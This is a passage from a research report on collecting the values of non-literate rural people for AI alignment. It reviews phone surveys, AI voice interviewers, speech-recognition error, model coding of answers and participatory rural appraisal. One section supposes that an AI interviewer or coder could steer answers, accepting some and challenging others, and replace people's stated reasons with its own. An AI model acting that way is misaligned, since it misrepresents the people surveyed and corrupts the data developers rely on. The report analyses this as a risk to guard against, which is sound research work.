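| L'Engle and colleagues, Ghana | None | 16 to 19, mostly on media and health | 1.2% |
| Lau and colleagues, Nigeria | None | 12, on background, voting and gender | 1.9% |
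| Raza and colleagues, Pakistan | None | One or two, on training and work | 17% |
| Golden and colleagues, Pakistan | Home visit | One, from a known politician | 17% |
| Tweheyo and colleagues, Uganda | Live call minutes earlier | Health habits | 45% |
| O'Meara and colleagues, Uganda | Training | Yes or no, on foods eaten | 74% |

Surveys did better when they were short or began with training or a conversation. The studies differ in too many ways to show how much each factor mattered, and their percentages don't all measure the same thing, since two studies counted anyone who pressed at least one key. Earlier contact is not enough, because Avdeenko's participants had all spoken to a live caller before. A team planning to use IVR should therefore have people practise on a phone during a home visit, with the same recorded voice they will hear in the survey.

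### How answers change over the phone

Even a live caller who reaches the right person may get a different answer than she would in person. Castaing, Contreras and colleagues (2025) tested this in rural Nigeria in *The Effect of Survey Mode on Data Quality*. They gave phones to 937 households so that nobody would be left out for lack of one, and asked people the same questions in person and by live phone call. A random half had the phone interview first, and the two interviews were about six days apart on average.

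Across 20 subjects, the phone average typically differed from the in-person average by about 17 per cent. People on the phone were more likely to say yes, and about 35 percentage points more likely to agree with statements about who or what controls their lives. A team might use similar statements to ask about values. The interviews did not include opposite statements, so it is unclear whether the extra agreement was acquiescence bias.

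Averages hid much of the inconsistency. Illness in the past month was 7 points more common by phone, but 23 per cent of people reported an illness only by phone and another 16 per cent only in person. The more answers people could choose from, the more often they changed their answer:

| Possible answers | People whose answer changed | Expected if everyone answered at random |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 50% |
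| 3 | 58% | 67% |
| 4 | 65% | 75% |
| 5 | 71% | 80% |
| 10 | 82% | 90% |

The last column is 1 − 1/k, the chance that two random answers differ when there are k possible answers. Much of the rise therefore comes from having more possible answers, since two random answers on a ten-step scale will rarely match. People's answers were only 8 to 14 points more consistent than random ones, which is a poor result for any of these formats. On the ten-step scale of wellbeing, a third of people changed their answer by three steps or more.

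People with more schooling changed their answers a little less often. The rate was about 4 points lower for people with primary education than for those without it, 5 points lower for those with secondary education and 7 points lower for those with higher education. The experiment never asked anyone the same question twice in the same way, so it can't show how much of the inconsistency comes from the phone. Some people would probably also have changed their answer between two home visits.

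The comparison also doesn't show which answers were closer to the truth. Castaing and colleagues suspect that people paid less attention over the phone. But the in-person interviews averaged almost four hours, though most of the relevant questions came early. The phone and in-person interviews also used different interviewers.

A smaller experiment with savings groups in Uganda had different results. In preliminary findings, Collins, Glazerman and Wuyts (2025), in *Survey Mode Effects on Financial and Livelihood Outcomes*, report that people interviewed in person reported more saving and less hunger than people interviewed by phone. They found no such differences in attitudes, but only 124 of the 1,333 people were assigned to in-person interviews, so the experiment could easily have missed moderate ones.

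Both experiments used live callers, so neither shows how people would express their values in a recorded call. The Nigerian results are still a good reason to have people choose between two concrete actions over the phone, rather than agree with a statement or use a ten-step scale. The team should also repeat some phone interviews in person and some by phone, to separate the effect of the phone from ordinary inconsistency in people's answers.

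### Voice forums

A voice forum lets people raise subjects themselves, whereas every survey described so far limits them to questions that someone else chose. CGNet Swara, a well-known example, began in the central Indian state of Chhattisgarh in 2010. Callers press one key to record a message or another to hear messages from others. Moderators check the recordings before publishing them. Villagers have used the service to report unpaid wages and broken water pumps, and to share songs. Some speak Gondi, a language that most Indian newspapers and officials don't use.

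Forums like this can be free for callers. On the employment line run by Raza's team, the computer rejects an incoming call and then calls the person back.

A team could open a similar phone line and invite people to say what a health assistant should never do. Callers might describe dangers that the designers hadn't thought of, and the team could use their words directly in test cases. The team should not publish the recordings, and it should tell callers before they speak that a company may use their words to train AI.

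The number of callers who hold a view says little about how common it is. People call if they have heard of the line, have something to complain about and are comfortable talking to a machine. Suppose 10 per cent of villagers are angry about the assistant, and angry people are ten times as likely to call as everyone else. Their share of the calls will be

(0.1 × 10) / (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1) = 53 per cent

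and a developer who counted messages would think that most villagers were angry. The rate of calling in can also differ greatly between groups for reasons that have little to do with opinions. After Raza's survey, 17 per cent of the numbers from a training organization called the employment line, compared with 41 per cent of those from a public job-matching service. Moderators add a further bias, because they decide which messages other callers hear and may respond to.

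### Where recorded calls are worth using

Phone surveys can follow up with people the team has already met. On a home visit, an interviewer can collect a woman's number, teach her to use the keypad and ask what times she is alone with the phone. Once the assistant is running, the team could call her each month with a recorded question such as "Has the machine ever told someone else what you asked it?" O'Meara and colleagues recommend interactive voice response (IVR) for this kind of repeated monitoring of a fixed group, since people can then use the training on many calls.

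**Finding people for a live interview.** *Interactive voice response surveys as a method for increasing the representativeness* used a short recorded survey in Malawi to find rural people for a later phone survey. People at about 24 per cent of the 24,924 numbers completed it. The first attempt brought in 8 per cent, and later attempts still added about 5 per cent each, so it was worth calling people who had not picked up the first few times.

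**Reporting back.** A recorded message can tell participants what the developer did with their answers, without requiring them to read or attend a meeting. If a woman shares her phone, the message should not mention contraception. In Golden's study, politicians made follow-up calls like this, and men whose first call had included a question were more likely to answer the next one. But the politicians did little with what they had learned. The calls did not lead them to visit the areas they had called more often, or improve voters' opinions of them.

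Recorded calls to random numbers are a poor way to estimate what non-literate people think. Those who answer are mostly young and educated, and quotas don't always help. In *A nationwide mobile phone survey for tobacco use in Tanzania*, the researchers could not find enough women aged 45 or over, and the cost of each interview rose steeply with age.

IVR is also unsuitable for explaining what an AI assistant is to someone who has never used one, because a recording can't check whether the listener has understood or ask a follow-up question when someone presses 3 for an unexpected reason. An AI voice interviewer might do both. The mobile operator in the Pakistani trial advised keeping recorded calls under five minutes. A short story with two ten-second answers takes about a minute if each answer plays twice, so a call could include three or four such choices at most.

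Live calls are better for all of this, and they are not very expensive. Avdeenko's came to about $4 per completed interview, and the World Bank's cost between about $8 in Burkina Faso and $13 in Nigeria. The Ugandan researchers estimate that a home visit costs about three times as much as a live call. If 57 per cent of people own a phone, as in low-income countries, a team that calls them and visits everyone else would spend

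0.57 × 1 + 0.43 × 3 = 1.86

times the cost of a call per person, or 62 per cent of the cost of visiting everyone. The real saving would be smaller, because someone first has to go from door to door to find out who has no phone, and the remaining visits would be more spread out.

Calling phone owners and visiting everyone else also makes the two groups harder to compare. If they disagree about Halima's secret, the reason could be their different lives or the different ways the team asked them. Visiting a random tenth of the phone owners as well would help to separate these two causes. The team could instead give out phones on the first visit, as Castaing's team did in Nigeria. Only about 8 per cent of the people there didn't complete the phone interview, and the gift had no detectable effect on people's answers. But a phone that a husband regards as the family's won't give his wife much privacy,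 so the team should ask about secrets during the visit.

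## AI voice interviewers and machine transcription

An AI voice interviewer is a speech system built on a language model. It can phone thousands of people at once and, unlike a recorded call, ask each of them a follow-up question. But the system also interprets what each person says, so its mistakes can enter the data before any researcher sees the answers.

### How a spoken answer becomes data

*Telephone Surveys Meet Conversational AI* (Lang and Eskenazi, 2025) describes the usual design for an AI voice interviewer, a chain of three programs. Speech recognition turns the respondent's voice into text. A language model uses that text and the conversation so far to write a reply, which a synthetic voice speaks. The system also needs a rule for deciding when someone has finished speaking, and a way to turn the transcript into answers that an analyst can count.

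Each step could change a woman's answer when the system asks whether the machine should tell Yusuf about Halima's question:

| Step | How it could change the answer |
|---|---|
| Detecting the end of speech | She says "Tell him", pauses, and adds "if the child is ill", but the system has already moved on |
| Speech recognition | The transcript leaves out the word "not" |
| Interpreting the answer | She says "That is between the two of them", and the model records a vote for secrecy |
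| Choosing a follow-up | The model asks, "Are you afraid he would be angry?", which suggests a reason |
| Synthetic voice | A male voice with a city accent makes her more guarded |

*AI Telephone Surveying* (Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues, 2025) reports the third of these errors in a US test. When the options included "very liberal" and "somewhat liberal" and a respondent said only "liberal", the system chose "somewhat liberal" without asking. Before the next round, the developers changed it to ask which one the respondent meant.

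Dalmia, Midha and Doshi (2026), in *FormBharo*, are piloting a system that enrols low-income mothers in rural Maharashtra in a health programme by phone. One language model picks the answer out of the transcript, fixed rules check it and choose the next question, and a second model only words that question. This is a good design for a survey because the models can't skip questions or add new ones. But the rules also end the call if someone fails to give a valid answer to certain questions after a few tries. In a survey, that would tend to exclude the women whose speech the software transcribes worst, and so turn transcription errors into non-response error.

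### Maurya's survey of 315 women

*Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI* (Maurya, 2026) is the most relevant field study. In late 2025, local volunteers asked 315 married women in rural Uttar Pradesh and Bihar to take the same ten-question survey in one of six ways. The questions began with age and schooling and ended with contraception and who decides whether the woman will have another child.

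| Mode | How it worked | Women | Average share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | A volunteer read the questions aloud and wrote down the answers | 60 | 46% |
| Web form | Women read the questions on a phone, with optional audio | 60 | 51% |
| Voice on the web | A synthetic voice asked, and women tapped an answer | 45 | 68% |
| Voice by phone | A synthetic voice asked, and women answered aloud | 60 | 74% |
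| Adapted AI voice | The phone system added respectful greetings, slower speech, reassurance and follow-ups | 45 | 83% |
| Most adapted AI voice | It also used local forms of address and listening sounds such as "hmm" | 45 | 89% |

Community health workers helped choose the voices, greetings and forms of address for the two adapted versions. The difference between those versions was not statistically significant, so the listening sounds may have added nothing.

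The women were not all non-literate. Maurya uses "low-literacy" for women without an undergraduate degree. Thirty-eight per cent had no formal schooling, 44 per cent had primary education and 18 per cent secondary, but Maurya does not report how many could read. At least some were not offline either, since both web modes needed a smartphone.

The volunteers may explain part of the result. Maurya assigned each of the 21 volunteers to a single mode for practical reasons, not at random, and each volunteer recruited 15 women. Each mode's results therefore depended on three or four volunteers and the places where they worked. Maurya found no significant differences between volunteers who used the same mode, but a test with so few volunteers could easily miss moderate differences. If volunteers accounted for 15 per cent of the variation in completion, the design effect would be 1 + 14 × 0.15 =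 3.1, and 45 women would be about as informative as 15 independent ones.

In the paper survey, the women answered fewer than five of the ten questions on average, even though the volunteers read every question aloud so that nobody needed to be able to read. This is strikingly low, since home surveys such as the DHS also cover contraception and their response rates rarely fall below 90 per cent. Perhaps the women did not want to discuss periods and pregnancy with a local volunteer who had to stick to a script. The study is therefore some evidence that an AI voice can do better than such volunteers, but not that it can do better than trained interviewers.

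Even in a group that averaged 89 per cent, most women may have refused the last question. If every woman in a group answered the first nine questions and refused the tenth, the average would be 90 per cent. Across all six modes, only 86 of the 315 women (27 per cent) answered the last question, about who decides whether to have another child. An alignment team would most want answers to questions like this one, but Maurya does not report how many women answered it in each mode.

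Finally, a completed survey may contain poor answers. A woman who politely says yes to everything will still complete the survey, and a friendly voice that keeps reassuring her might make her more likely to agree. Maurya acknowledges that the study did not check whether the answers were true or consistent.

### Telling people that they are talking to a machine

Maurya did not get approval from an ethics board, and told neither the participants nor the health workers that the voice was an AI. The reason given for not telling them is that people with little experience of AI might need extra training to understand what this meant. The women gave spoken consent and could skip any question. But the most adapted version said "hmm" and "samajh gayi" ("I understood") in a woman's voice, so participants had good reason to think a woman was listening.

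That is a poor reason to withhold the information. GiveDirectly explained a more complicated algorithm with a story about two phone users. An AI voice interviewer only needs to say, "I am a machine that talks. No person is on this call, but people will later listen to what you say."

Not telling people that the interviewer is a machine also makes the results less useful. A woman who knows might say more because she is less worried about gossip, or less because she can't tell who will hear the recording. A team that does tell people can't assume it would get Maurya's completion rates.

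Leybzon and colleagues told people at the start of the call that the interviewer was an AI. In their second round, 29 of the 70 people who answered hung up during the introduction, although all belonged to a survey panel and had chosen to take surveys by phone. The test had no human callers for comparison, so some of them might have hung up on a human too. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), people who knew they were dealing with an AI still rated it above the midpoint for friendliness, clarity and impartiality, but these ratings exclude anyone who refused to take part.

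A person could also start the call, explain the AI, get consent and then hand over to it. Marlar and Leon say in *Gallup Launches Research on AI Phone Interviewing* that US law may require an arrangement like this. In a village, the interviewer could do the same in person and stay nearby in case the woman has trouble with the machine.

### Comparisons with human interviewers

The larger tests of AI phone interviewing mostly involved people who could read. Lang and Eskenazi's system made 2,539 direct calls in Peru, mainly to university students, and 131 people (5.2 per cent) completed the interview. It handled questions with fixed answers well, but usually accepted a short or vague reply and moved on. Interviews averaged seven minutes, when a human interviewer would have taken about 15. The lack of follow-up matters for research on values, where people's reasons are often the most useful part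 of their answers. The study had no comparison group interviewed by humans, so the researchers could compare the transcripts only with what experienced interviewers typically collect.

Gallup has tested AI interviewers with more than half a million call attempts in seven languages on four continents. Marlar and Leon say many US respondents rated the experience positively, but they do not report how answers to an AI differed from answers to a person. They think an AI might reduce social desirability bias, but that the bias could persist if the voice sounds human enough.

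Two studies compared AI and human interviewers directly. In *Can AI interview?* (2026), answers to an AI were as relevant as answers to trained but non-expert interviewers, and not detectably less specific. But these interviews were by text chat, and the script left out the friendly introduction that human interviewers normally use. *AI Conversational Interviewing* found that people answer in different styles by voice and by text, so results from typed chats may not apply to calls.

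The other comparison used voice and was much larger. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) studied job interviews for customer-service work in the Philippines. The experiment covered 70,884 applications and randomly assigned applicants to an AI interviewer, a human one or a choice between the two, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). Applicants who talked to the AI were 12 per cent more likely to get an offer, and those hired were no less productive. But job applicants have a strong reason to answer fully, and the employer later finds out whether the interview picked good workers, a check that a survey of values lacks.

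A trial planned in Kenya comes closer to what an alignment team needs. *Validating AI Voice Agent Methodologies for Behavioral Data Collection in Kenya* describes a plan to randomly assign 800 people to a phone interview about vaccines with either a person or an AI. Outside reviewers will rate 150 to 200 transcripts without knowing whether a person or an AI asked the questions. The trial will also test for socially desirable answers and repeat a question about immunization to check that answers are consistent. No results appear to be public yet, and they would not cover people without a phone. No published trial seems to have compared AI with trained human interviewers among non-literate people.

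The evidence so far on how offline and non-literate people cope with AI interviewers is mostly anecdotal. *Can AI Voice Assistants Really Replace Enumerators in Field Interviews?*, a blog post by the consultancy Innovision, describes a farmer in Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh, who did not understand a question. The AI repeated it word for word three times, until a human interviewer put it more simply. Developers can program a system to rephrase questions, and newer language models do this easily. But then people hear different versions of a question, and the research team has to check whether those versions still mean the same thing.

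### How often speech recognition gets words wrong

The standard measure of transcription accuracy is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

Word error rate can exceed 100 per cent if a system adds enough words that nobody said. *Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems on 536 hours of unscripted conversation in 15 Indian languages, using a version of the measure that accepts different spellings. The lowest error rates were 5 per cent in Hindi, 18 per cent in Bhojpuri and 25 per cent in Maithili. The choice of system matters a great deal, since OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe had error rates of 34, 49 and 60 per cent in the same languages. Newer systems may do better.

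Error rates were particularly high in north Bihar, where many people speak Maithili or Bhojpuri. Two of Maurya's four districts are there, but Maurya doesn't report how accurately the system transcribed the women's answers.

Transcription error rates tended to be lower in cities than elsewhere. They were highest for people who had moved away from their region, reaching 55 to 65 per cent for Chhattisgarhi speakers in Tamil Nadu. Women's speech produced slightly fewer errors than men's, and people over 45 had fewer than those aged 18 to 22. However, Bhogale and colleagues recruited their speakers through an online community, so elderly women who have never been online had little chance of taking part, and their speech may be harder to transcribe.

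Specialized subjects may also raise error rates. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts* (Chandrashekar, Singh and Pedapudi, 2026) tested up to ten systems on 10,934 recordings about farming. The lowest error rates were 16 per cent in Hindi and 35 per cent in Odia, compared with 5 and 14 per cent in *Voice of India*. Different spelling rules may explain some of the gap.

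Small transcription errors add up over an interview. Dalmia and colleagues had five Hindi-speaking women record answers to an enrolment form, some of them in noisy places or far from the microphone, and assembled the recordings into 960 simulated calls. With perfect transcripts, 11 language models filled in 93 to 100 per cent of the fields correctly. With machine transcripts, the typical model's accuracy fell by 7 to 14 percentage points, depending on the speech recognition system, and one combination of model and speech recognition system fell by 41 points. When the researchers tested each answer separately, the typical drop was at most about 3 points. A team should therefore test a system on whole interviews before using it. The recorded answers were also clear and scripted, while real callers hesitate and correct themselves.

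### How one missing word reverses a preference

In Hindi, a woman who wants Halima's question kept secret might say, "Machine ko nahin batana chahiye" ("The machine should not tell"). If the software misses "nahin" ("not"), the transcript reads "The machine should tell." One of the five words is missing, so the word error rate is 20 per cent, the same as if the software had only misspelt "machine".

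Suppose that 55 per cent of women want secrecy and the software drops "nahin" from one in ten of their answers. If it makes no errors in the other direction, then

recorded support = true support × (1 − share of negatives lost) = 55 × 0.9 = 49.5 per cent

and the majority appears to want the husband to know. In a reward model based on the Bradley-Terry formula, the score gap changes from +0.20 in favour of secrecy to −0.02. Random guessing pulls results towards 50 per cent but can't push them past it. Lost negatives can, because they all move answers in the same direction.

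Dropped negatives can also make groups that agree appear to disagree. If the software drops 2 per cent of the negatives in Hindi and 10 per cent in Maithili, measured support for secrecy will be 53.9 per cent among Hindi speakers and 49.5 per cent among Maithili speakers, even though the two groups have identical views. The word error rate doesn't measure how often a system drops negatives, so the team has to test that itself.

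Short answers are especially risky because they give the software little context. In *Voice of India*, Amazon's system had an error rate of about 10 per cent for utterances longer than five seconds and 19 per cent for those under two seconds. It is therefore safer to give each option a distinct name, such as the drum and the pot from the card exercise, than to rely on "tell" and "not tell". The system can then play back the option it recorded and ask the woman to confirm it.

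### Languages without a script

Some languages have no usual written form for software to transcribe speech into. *Cultivating Spoken Language Technologies for Unwritten Languages* (Reitmaier, Raju and colleagues, 2024) describes work with Banjara farmers in western India who speak Gormati, which has no script of its own. Only a few people can write it, using the script for Hindi and Marathi, so the researchers built a system that needs no written Gormati.

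Over several visits, Reitmaier and colleagues showed people 30 photos of crops, animals and tools and recorded them describing how they used or looked after them. The researchers had hoped for 30 hours of speech but collected only 3 hours and 43 minutes, because contributors found it hard to see what the recordings were for. Software trained on more widely spoken languages converted each recording into a sequence of speech sounds, and a second program learned which sequences went with which photo. A farmer could then talk about a crop, and an app would show the photos that matched best. The researchers report that the app gave reliable results in the village.

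An alignment team could use this method to sort spoken stories by subject, for example to find all those about midwives, but probably not by opinion. A woman who praises a midwife for lying to husbands will use many of the same words as a woman who condemns her, so a Gormati speaker has to listen to tell the difference. The Banjara project also had young people with smartphones record their elders, which suits conversations about millet but not about family secrets.

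Most developers can't use a recording in Gormati unless someone translates it, and translation can change what people meant. Reitmaier and colleagues give an example from rural South Africa, where the phrase "are we walking together?" means roughly the same as the English "are we on the same page?" As a translation, the English phrase replaces the image of people keeping pace with each other with one that comes from reading.

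Suppose a villager says that a health assistant should "walk with her." A translator might write that the assistant should "agree with her," and a developer could then train it to flatter people. She may have meant that it should go at her pace, or not abandon her halfway through a problem. The translator should keep the original phrase next to the English and note its possible meanings. The interviewer can also ask her what the assistant would do if it were walking with her, and use her answer in a scoring rubric.

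### When a model writes its own values into the data

After transcription, someone has to sort the answers into categories. In *AI in qualitative research*, Singh and Kumar had several language models sort more than 4,000 Swahili descriptions of people's jobs into 21 categories. The models matched human coders 80 to 87 per cent of the time. They did worst with short answers and with jobs that fit two categories, such as selling chickens, which could be farming or retail. These were older models, and current ones would probably do better. But values are harder to sort than jobs, and the model may already be biased towards one of the categories.

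Suppose that of 100 women, 40 clearly want the machine to tell Yusuf, 30 clearly want it to keep Halima's secret, and 30 say something unclear, such as "that is between husband and wife". The developer has already trained its model to protect privacy. If that model codes the interviews and counts every unclear answer as support for secrecy, the result will be 60 to 40 for secrecy. The developer will conclude that villagers agree with its rule, even though most of the women with a clear view opposed it.

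This is circular, because the interviews were supposed to correct the model's values and have instead reproduced them. It can happen before the answers are coded. A model might challenge women who say the husband should know but accept the opposite answer without comment, so that some women give in. It might also summarize "he will beat her" as "she has a right to privacy", which replaces the woman's reason with one supplied by the model. There is little direct evidence on how large these effects are for questions about values.

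Asking people to confirm the model's interpretation does not fully solve the problem. In a web survey reported in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2026), chatbots coded people's answers during the interview. The chatbots did moderately well, but because respondents tended to agree with them, they recorded slightly more categories than applied. Villagers who want to be polite to a visitor's machine may well agree with it too.

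Human interviewers also influence answers, but they differ from one another, so a team can detect their influence by assigning them to respondents at random and comparing the answers. If one model conducts every interview, the team has no other interviewer to compare it with. Jabarian and Henkel count the AI's consistency as an advantage in hiring, but in a survey of values, a consistent interviewer could push every answer in the same direction.

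### Checking the model's work

Human double-coding is the most direct check. Two people who speak the dialect listen to a random tenth of the recordings and code the answers separately, without seeing the model's transcript or codes. The team should then count the disagreements and check their direction. Suppose the model's codes differ from the human codes on 20 of 200 answers. If the differences split evenly, the overall percentage does not change. If the model coded 18 of the 20 as favouring secrecy, measured support for secrecy rises by (18 − 2) / 200, or 8 points. If errors were equally likely in both directions, at least 18 of the 20 would favour secrecy only about once in 5,000 times.

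Singh and Kumar recommend having people review the answers that a model marks as uncertain. That saves time, but it would miss cases where the model is confidently wrong, so the team needs the random sample too.

Before the survey, the team can also test the system on answers whose meaning the team already knows, as Dalmia and colleagues did. Local women could record equal numbers of answers for and against telling Yusuf, including some that are deliberately unclear. If the system gets more answers wrong on one side than the other, the team should fix it or use a different one. A second model from another company can help, but models trained on similar text may have the same leanings.

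Reading a summary back to the speaker works better if she can't just say yes. The interviewer can play part of her recording, then read out two summaries, one with the meaning reversed, and ask which is closer to what she meant. If she picks the reversed one, she may not have been following, or the system may have misrecorded her answer, so a person should listen to the whole recording.

All of this requires the team to keep the audio, because they can't tell from a transcript what it leaves out. Survey teams often don't listen to their recordings, even when people conduct the interviews. Sayouti, Wuyts and Glazerman (2025), in *Automating Survey Quality Control Using AI*, estimate that teams can realistically check only 5 to 10 per cent by hand, and note that supervisors often don't speak the local language. They tried open-source transcription in Tanzania and Nigeria and found its baseline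 performance acceptable. Building on it to check every interview for problems is still a proposal, and less common languages will need software trained on local recordings.

In a first survey of non-literate villagers, a person should ask the questions and correct a transcript drafted by software. The team can try an AI voice interviewer with a randomly chosen tenth of the respondents, after telling them it is an AI, and compare their answers with those of the other respondents. The team should also save the model's version and instructions with the recordings, since a later update could change how it asks questions or codes the answers.

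## Participatory rural appraisal and village deliberation

In interviews and phone surveys, researchers question people one at a time. But neighbours share and enforce many of the rules an AI assistant could break, such as who may know about a family's debts. In participatory rural appraisal (PRA), groups answer questions by mapping, ranking and scoring things with seeds, stones or drawings, so nobody has to read. In deliberation, groups also hear information and arguments before giving their views. Researchers have used both methods for decades on farming, poverty and local planning, but hardly ever on AI.

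### From rushed visits to village analysis

In *The Origins and Practice of Participatory Rural Appraisal*, the development scholar Robert Chambers (1994) recounts that visiting experts in the 1970s tended to stay near roads, travel in the dry season and talk to men and better-off people. Their long questionnaires often led to late, inaccurate reports that nobody used. Researchers responded with rapid rural appraisal, a set of quicker methods such as walks through the fields and open-ended interviews. Participatory rural appraisal (PRA) followed around 1988, when teams in Kenya and India began having villagers do more of the analysis themselves. PRA also drew on anthropology, studies of farming, and the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire's idea that poor people can and should analyse their own situation.

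Chambers distinguishes rapid appraisal from PRA by who does the analysis. In rapid appraisal, outsiders collect information and take it away, whereas in PRA they help local people investigate, plan and often act. By this definition, a team that photographs a village's seed scores and sends them to an AI developer is doing rapid appraisal. Chambers was already complaining in 1994 that some people relabelled rapid appraisal as participatory. To count as PRA, the exercise would have to be useful to the village too, perhaps by helping it show the district farm office what kind of advice it wants.

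*Participatory Rural Appraisal (PRA)* (Chambers, 1994) reports that the evidence available at the time showed high validity and reliability. But much of that evidence concerned things an outsider could check, such as rainfall or the number of households. Villagers' views on how an AI should behave can't be checked this way, because there is no outside record of them.

### Mapping who lives where

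A social map shows every home in a village. A facilitator asks people who know the place well to draw its paths, wells and boundaries on the ground and then mark each household, while onlookers correct them. She copies the map onto paper, numbers the households and writes a card for each one. Villagers can then sort the cards into piles, such as homes with and without a phone.

*How to generate statistics and influence policy using participatory methods in research* (Barahona and Levy, 2003) describes how researchers used participatory mapping in Malawi to check the size of the rural population. Groups in 54 villages mapped 6,326 households, and interviewers then visited the households to count their members. The results implied a national rural population of 11.5 million, compared with 8.5 million in the 1998 census.

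Barahona and Levy suspect that the census missed people, but the statistical office did not take up their offer to compare the figures village by village. Malawi's next census, in 2008, counted only about 11 million rural people, even after eight more years of rapid growth. Either both censuses missed millions or the village counts were too high, perhaps because neighbouring villages claimed some of the same homes.

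The cards are useful even if the national total was wrong. In a village that has no list of residents, a team can use them as a sampling frame by shuffling them and drawing households at random. A separate group of women should check the map, since the men who drew it may have left out a widow's hut or a family they look down on. The group should sort the cards only by what everyone already knows. Asking it to pick out the wives who use contraceptive injections would expose women like Halima to the whole village.

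### Ranking two things at a time

Pairwise ranking finds out which of several things matters most to a group. Suppose a village has listed six worries about a farming assistant, including bad advice, wasted phone credit and gossip about debts. The facilitator chooses an object to stand for each worry, such as a dead maize leaf for bad advice. She holds up two objects, asks which worry is greater and why, and marks the winner in a grid on the ground. She continues until the group has compared every pair. For n worries, the number of pairs is

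n × (n − 1) / 2

so six worries take 15 comparisons. The worry that wins most often comes first.

Each square in the grid records one public decision by the group, so it does not show thirty people's individual preferences. The reasons people give can be more useful than the ranking. For example, if someone says that a bad harvest lasts a year but shame lasts a lifetime, the team learns why the group ranked gossip first.

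A village can also rank things in a circle, even when everyone in it has a clear and consistent view. Suppose it has three groups of equal size:

| Group | Greatest worry | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Gossip | Bad advice | Wasted credit |
| Older men | Bad advice | Wasted credit | Gossip |
| Young men | Wasted credit | Gossip | Bad advice |

If the village votes on each pair of worries, gossip beats bad advice, bad advice beats wasted credit, and wasted credit beats gossip, each time by two to one. A facilitator in a hurry might compare gossip with bad advice, compare the winner with wasted credit, and report that wasted credit came first. If she had started with a different pair, a different worry would have come first. The Bradley-Terry model can't represent this cycle, so it would give all three worries the same score and predict an even split on every pair. The team should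 therefore ask each group separately to compare every pair.

### Scoring with seeds, and what a total hides

In matrix scoring, a group compares several options on several criteria. The facilitator describes the options and asks what is good and bad about each, and the answers become the criteria. She rewords the bad points so that a higher score is always better, for example by turning "leads to debt" into "keeps us out of debt". She draws a grid with a symbol for each option across the top and one for each criterion down the side. The group discusses one row at a time and scores each option by putting up to ten seeds in its square. At the end, the facilitator asks about the highest and lowest scores.

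In an invented example, a farmer asks a talking machine what to do about pests in his maize. One version gives a single instruction, another describes two or three choices, and a third asks about his field and his money before it advises him. The village scores them like this:

| Criterion | One instruction | Several choices | Asks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Easy to pass on to the family | 9 | 5 | 6 |
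| Respects what we know | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Keeps us out of debt | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| **Total** | **24** | **24** | **24** |

People in the village think that a single instruction is by far the quickest and also the most likely to get them into debt. A developer who saw only the totals would miss this and conclude that the village doesn't care how the assistant behaves.

Adding up the seeds assumes that every criterion matters equally. If debt counts double, asking first wins with 32, ahead of several choices with 30 and one instruction with 26. If speed counts double, one instruction wins with 34 and asking first comes last with 27. The result also depends on which criteria are listed. Short answers score well on both "quick" and "easy to pass on", and without the second, the totals would be 15, 19 and 18. The facilitator can give the group another 20 seeds to divide among the criteria, to show roughly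 how much each matters. She should also ask whether any score is so low that nothing could make up for it.

A single square can hide a disagreement. The six seeds under "keeps us out of debt" for the version that gives several choices might mean that everyone thought it fairly safe. Alternatively, the men may have wanted ten seeds because they like to weigh up a loan themselves, and the women two because they expect the men to buy the most expensive spray.

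### Whose view a public session records

While advising a British-funded farming project among the Bhil, an indigenous people of western India, the anthropologist David Mosse saw how such disagreements disappear. From 1992, teams of eight to ten outsiders stayed in villages for up to four days to map fields, rank trees and discuss problems. Mosse (1993) explains in *Authority, Gender and Knowledge* that the sessions felt informal to the visitors but not to the villagers, because they took place in schools and other public spaces, in front of influential strangers who might bring money.

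Mosse argues that people in this position present the community's "official view" of itself, in which everyone agrees and things are as they ought to be. Leaders can also present their own interests as everyone's. In one session, a village head who wanted the contract for a school building described it as a community need.

Very few women attended, and those who did came and went. The sessions fell in the weeding season, and custom kept Bhil women out of most public events. Some who tried the exercises got bored and began to sing. Even when women said what they needed, such as a hospital, a flour mill or a village shop, staff could easily leave it out of their summaries because it did not fit the project's categories. Mosse also cites a group of women in Sierra Leone who could not draw the improvements they wanted. "The changes we need cannot be drawn," they said, referring to overwork, trouble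 between co-wives and violence from husbands.

Informal methods can also frighten people. A village in Madhya Pradesh refused to cooperate, and the team left after a day. Many people in the area feared losing their land, and mapping looked like surveyors' work. When visitors sat on the ground to seem friendly, one woman warned that "tomorrow you will be sitting on our heads".

Mosse's evidence comes from the early stages of one project, and he did not compare what people said in public with what they said in private. He also says his paper is not a general case against PRA. There are firmer numbers on who speaks from a project in Kampala, Uganda's capital. Humphreys et al. (2020) interviewed 2,312 randomly selected residents about city policies before inviting some of them to public meetings. Bosancianu et al. (2020), reporting on the same project, found that men and native speakers of Luganda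 took part at significantly higher rates than women and people with other first languages.

*Participation: The New Tyranny?* (2001), an essay collection edited by Bill Cooke and Uma Kothari, extended such doubts to the whole movement. The editors ask whether outside facilitators override legitimate ways of making decisions, whether group discussion strengthens those who already have power, and whether participatory methods crowd out better ones. Cooke's chapter draws on social psychology to argue that groups sometimes take bigger risks than their members would alone, or settle on a plan that nobody wants because each person thinks the others want it. In another chapter, Mosse returns to the Indian project and argues that villagers learned to ask for what it could supply, and that staff then recorded these requests as local needs.

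The essays show convincingly that these things can happen, but not how often. The last problem seems especially likely with AI. A company that says it wants to build an assistant that keeps secrets will probably hear that villagers value secrecy.

### Separate groups, private scores and comparable numbers

Mosse's suggested remedies include smaller neighbourhood groups, female staff who spend time with women where they work, and more use of stories and songs. He also advises against setting priorities in public until the team knows the village well. Many PRA practitioners already hold separate sessions for men and women, or for richer and poorer people. The groups can fill in the same matrix, and the facilitator can then ask each group why it thinks the other answered differently. She should not show the women's scores to their husbands if the subject is as sensitive as Halima's injections.

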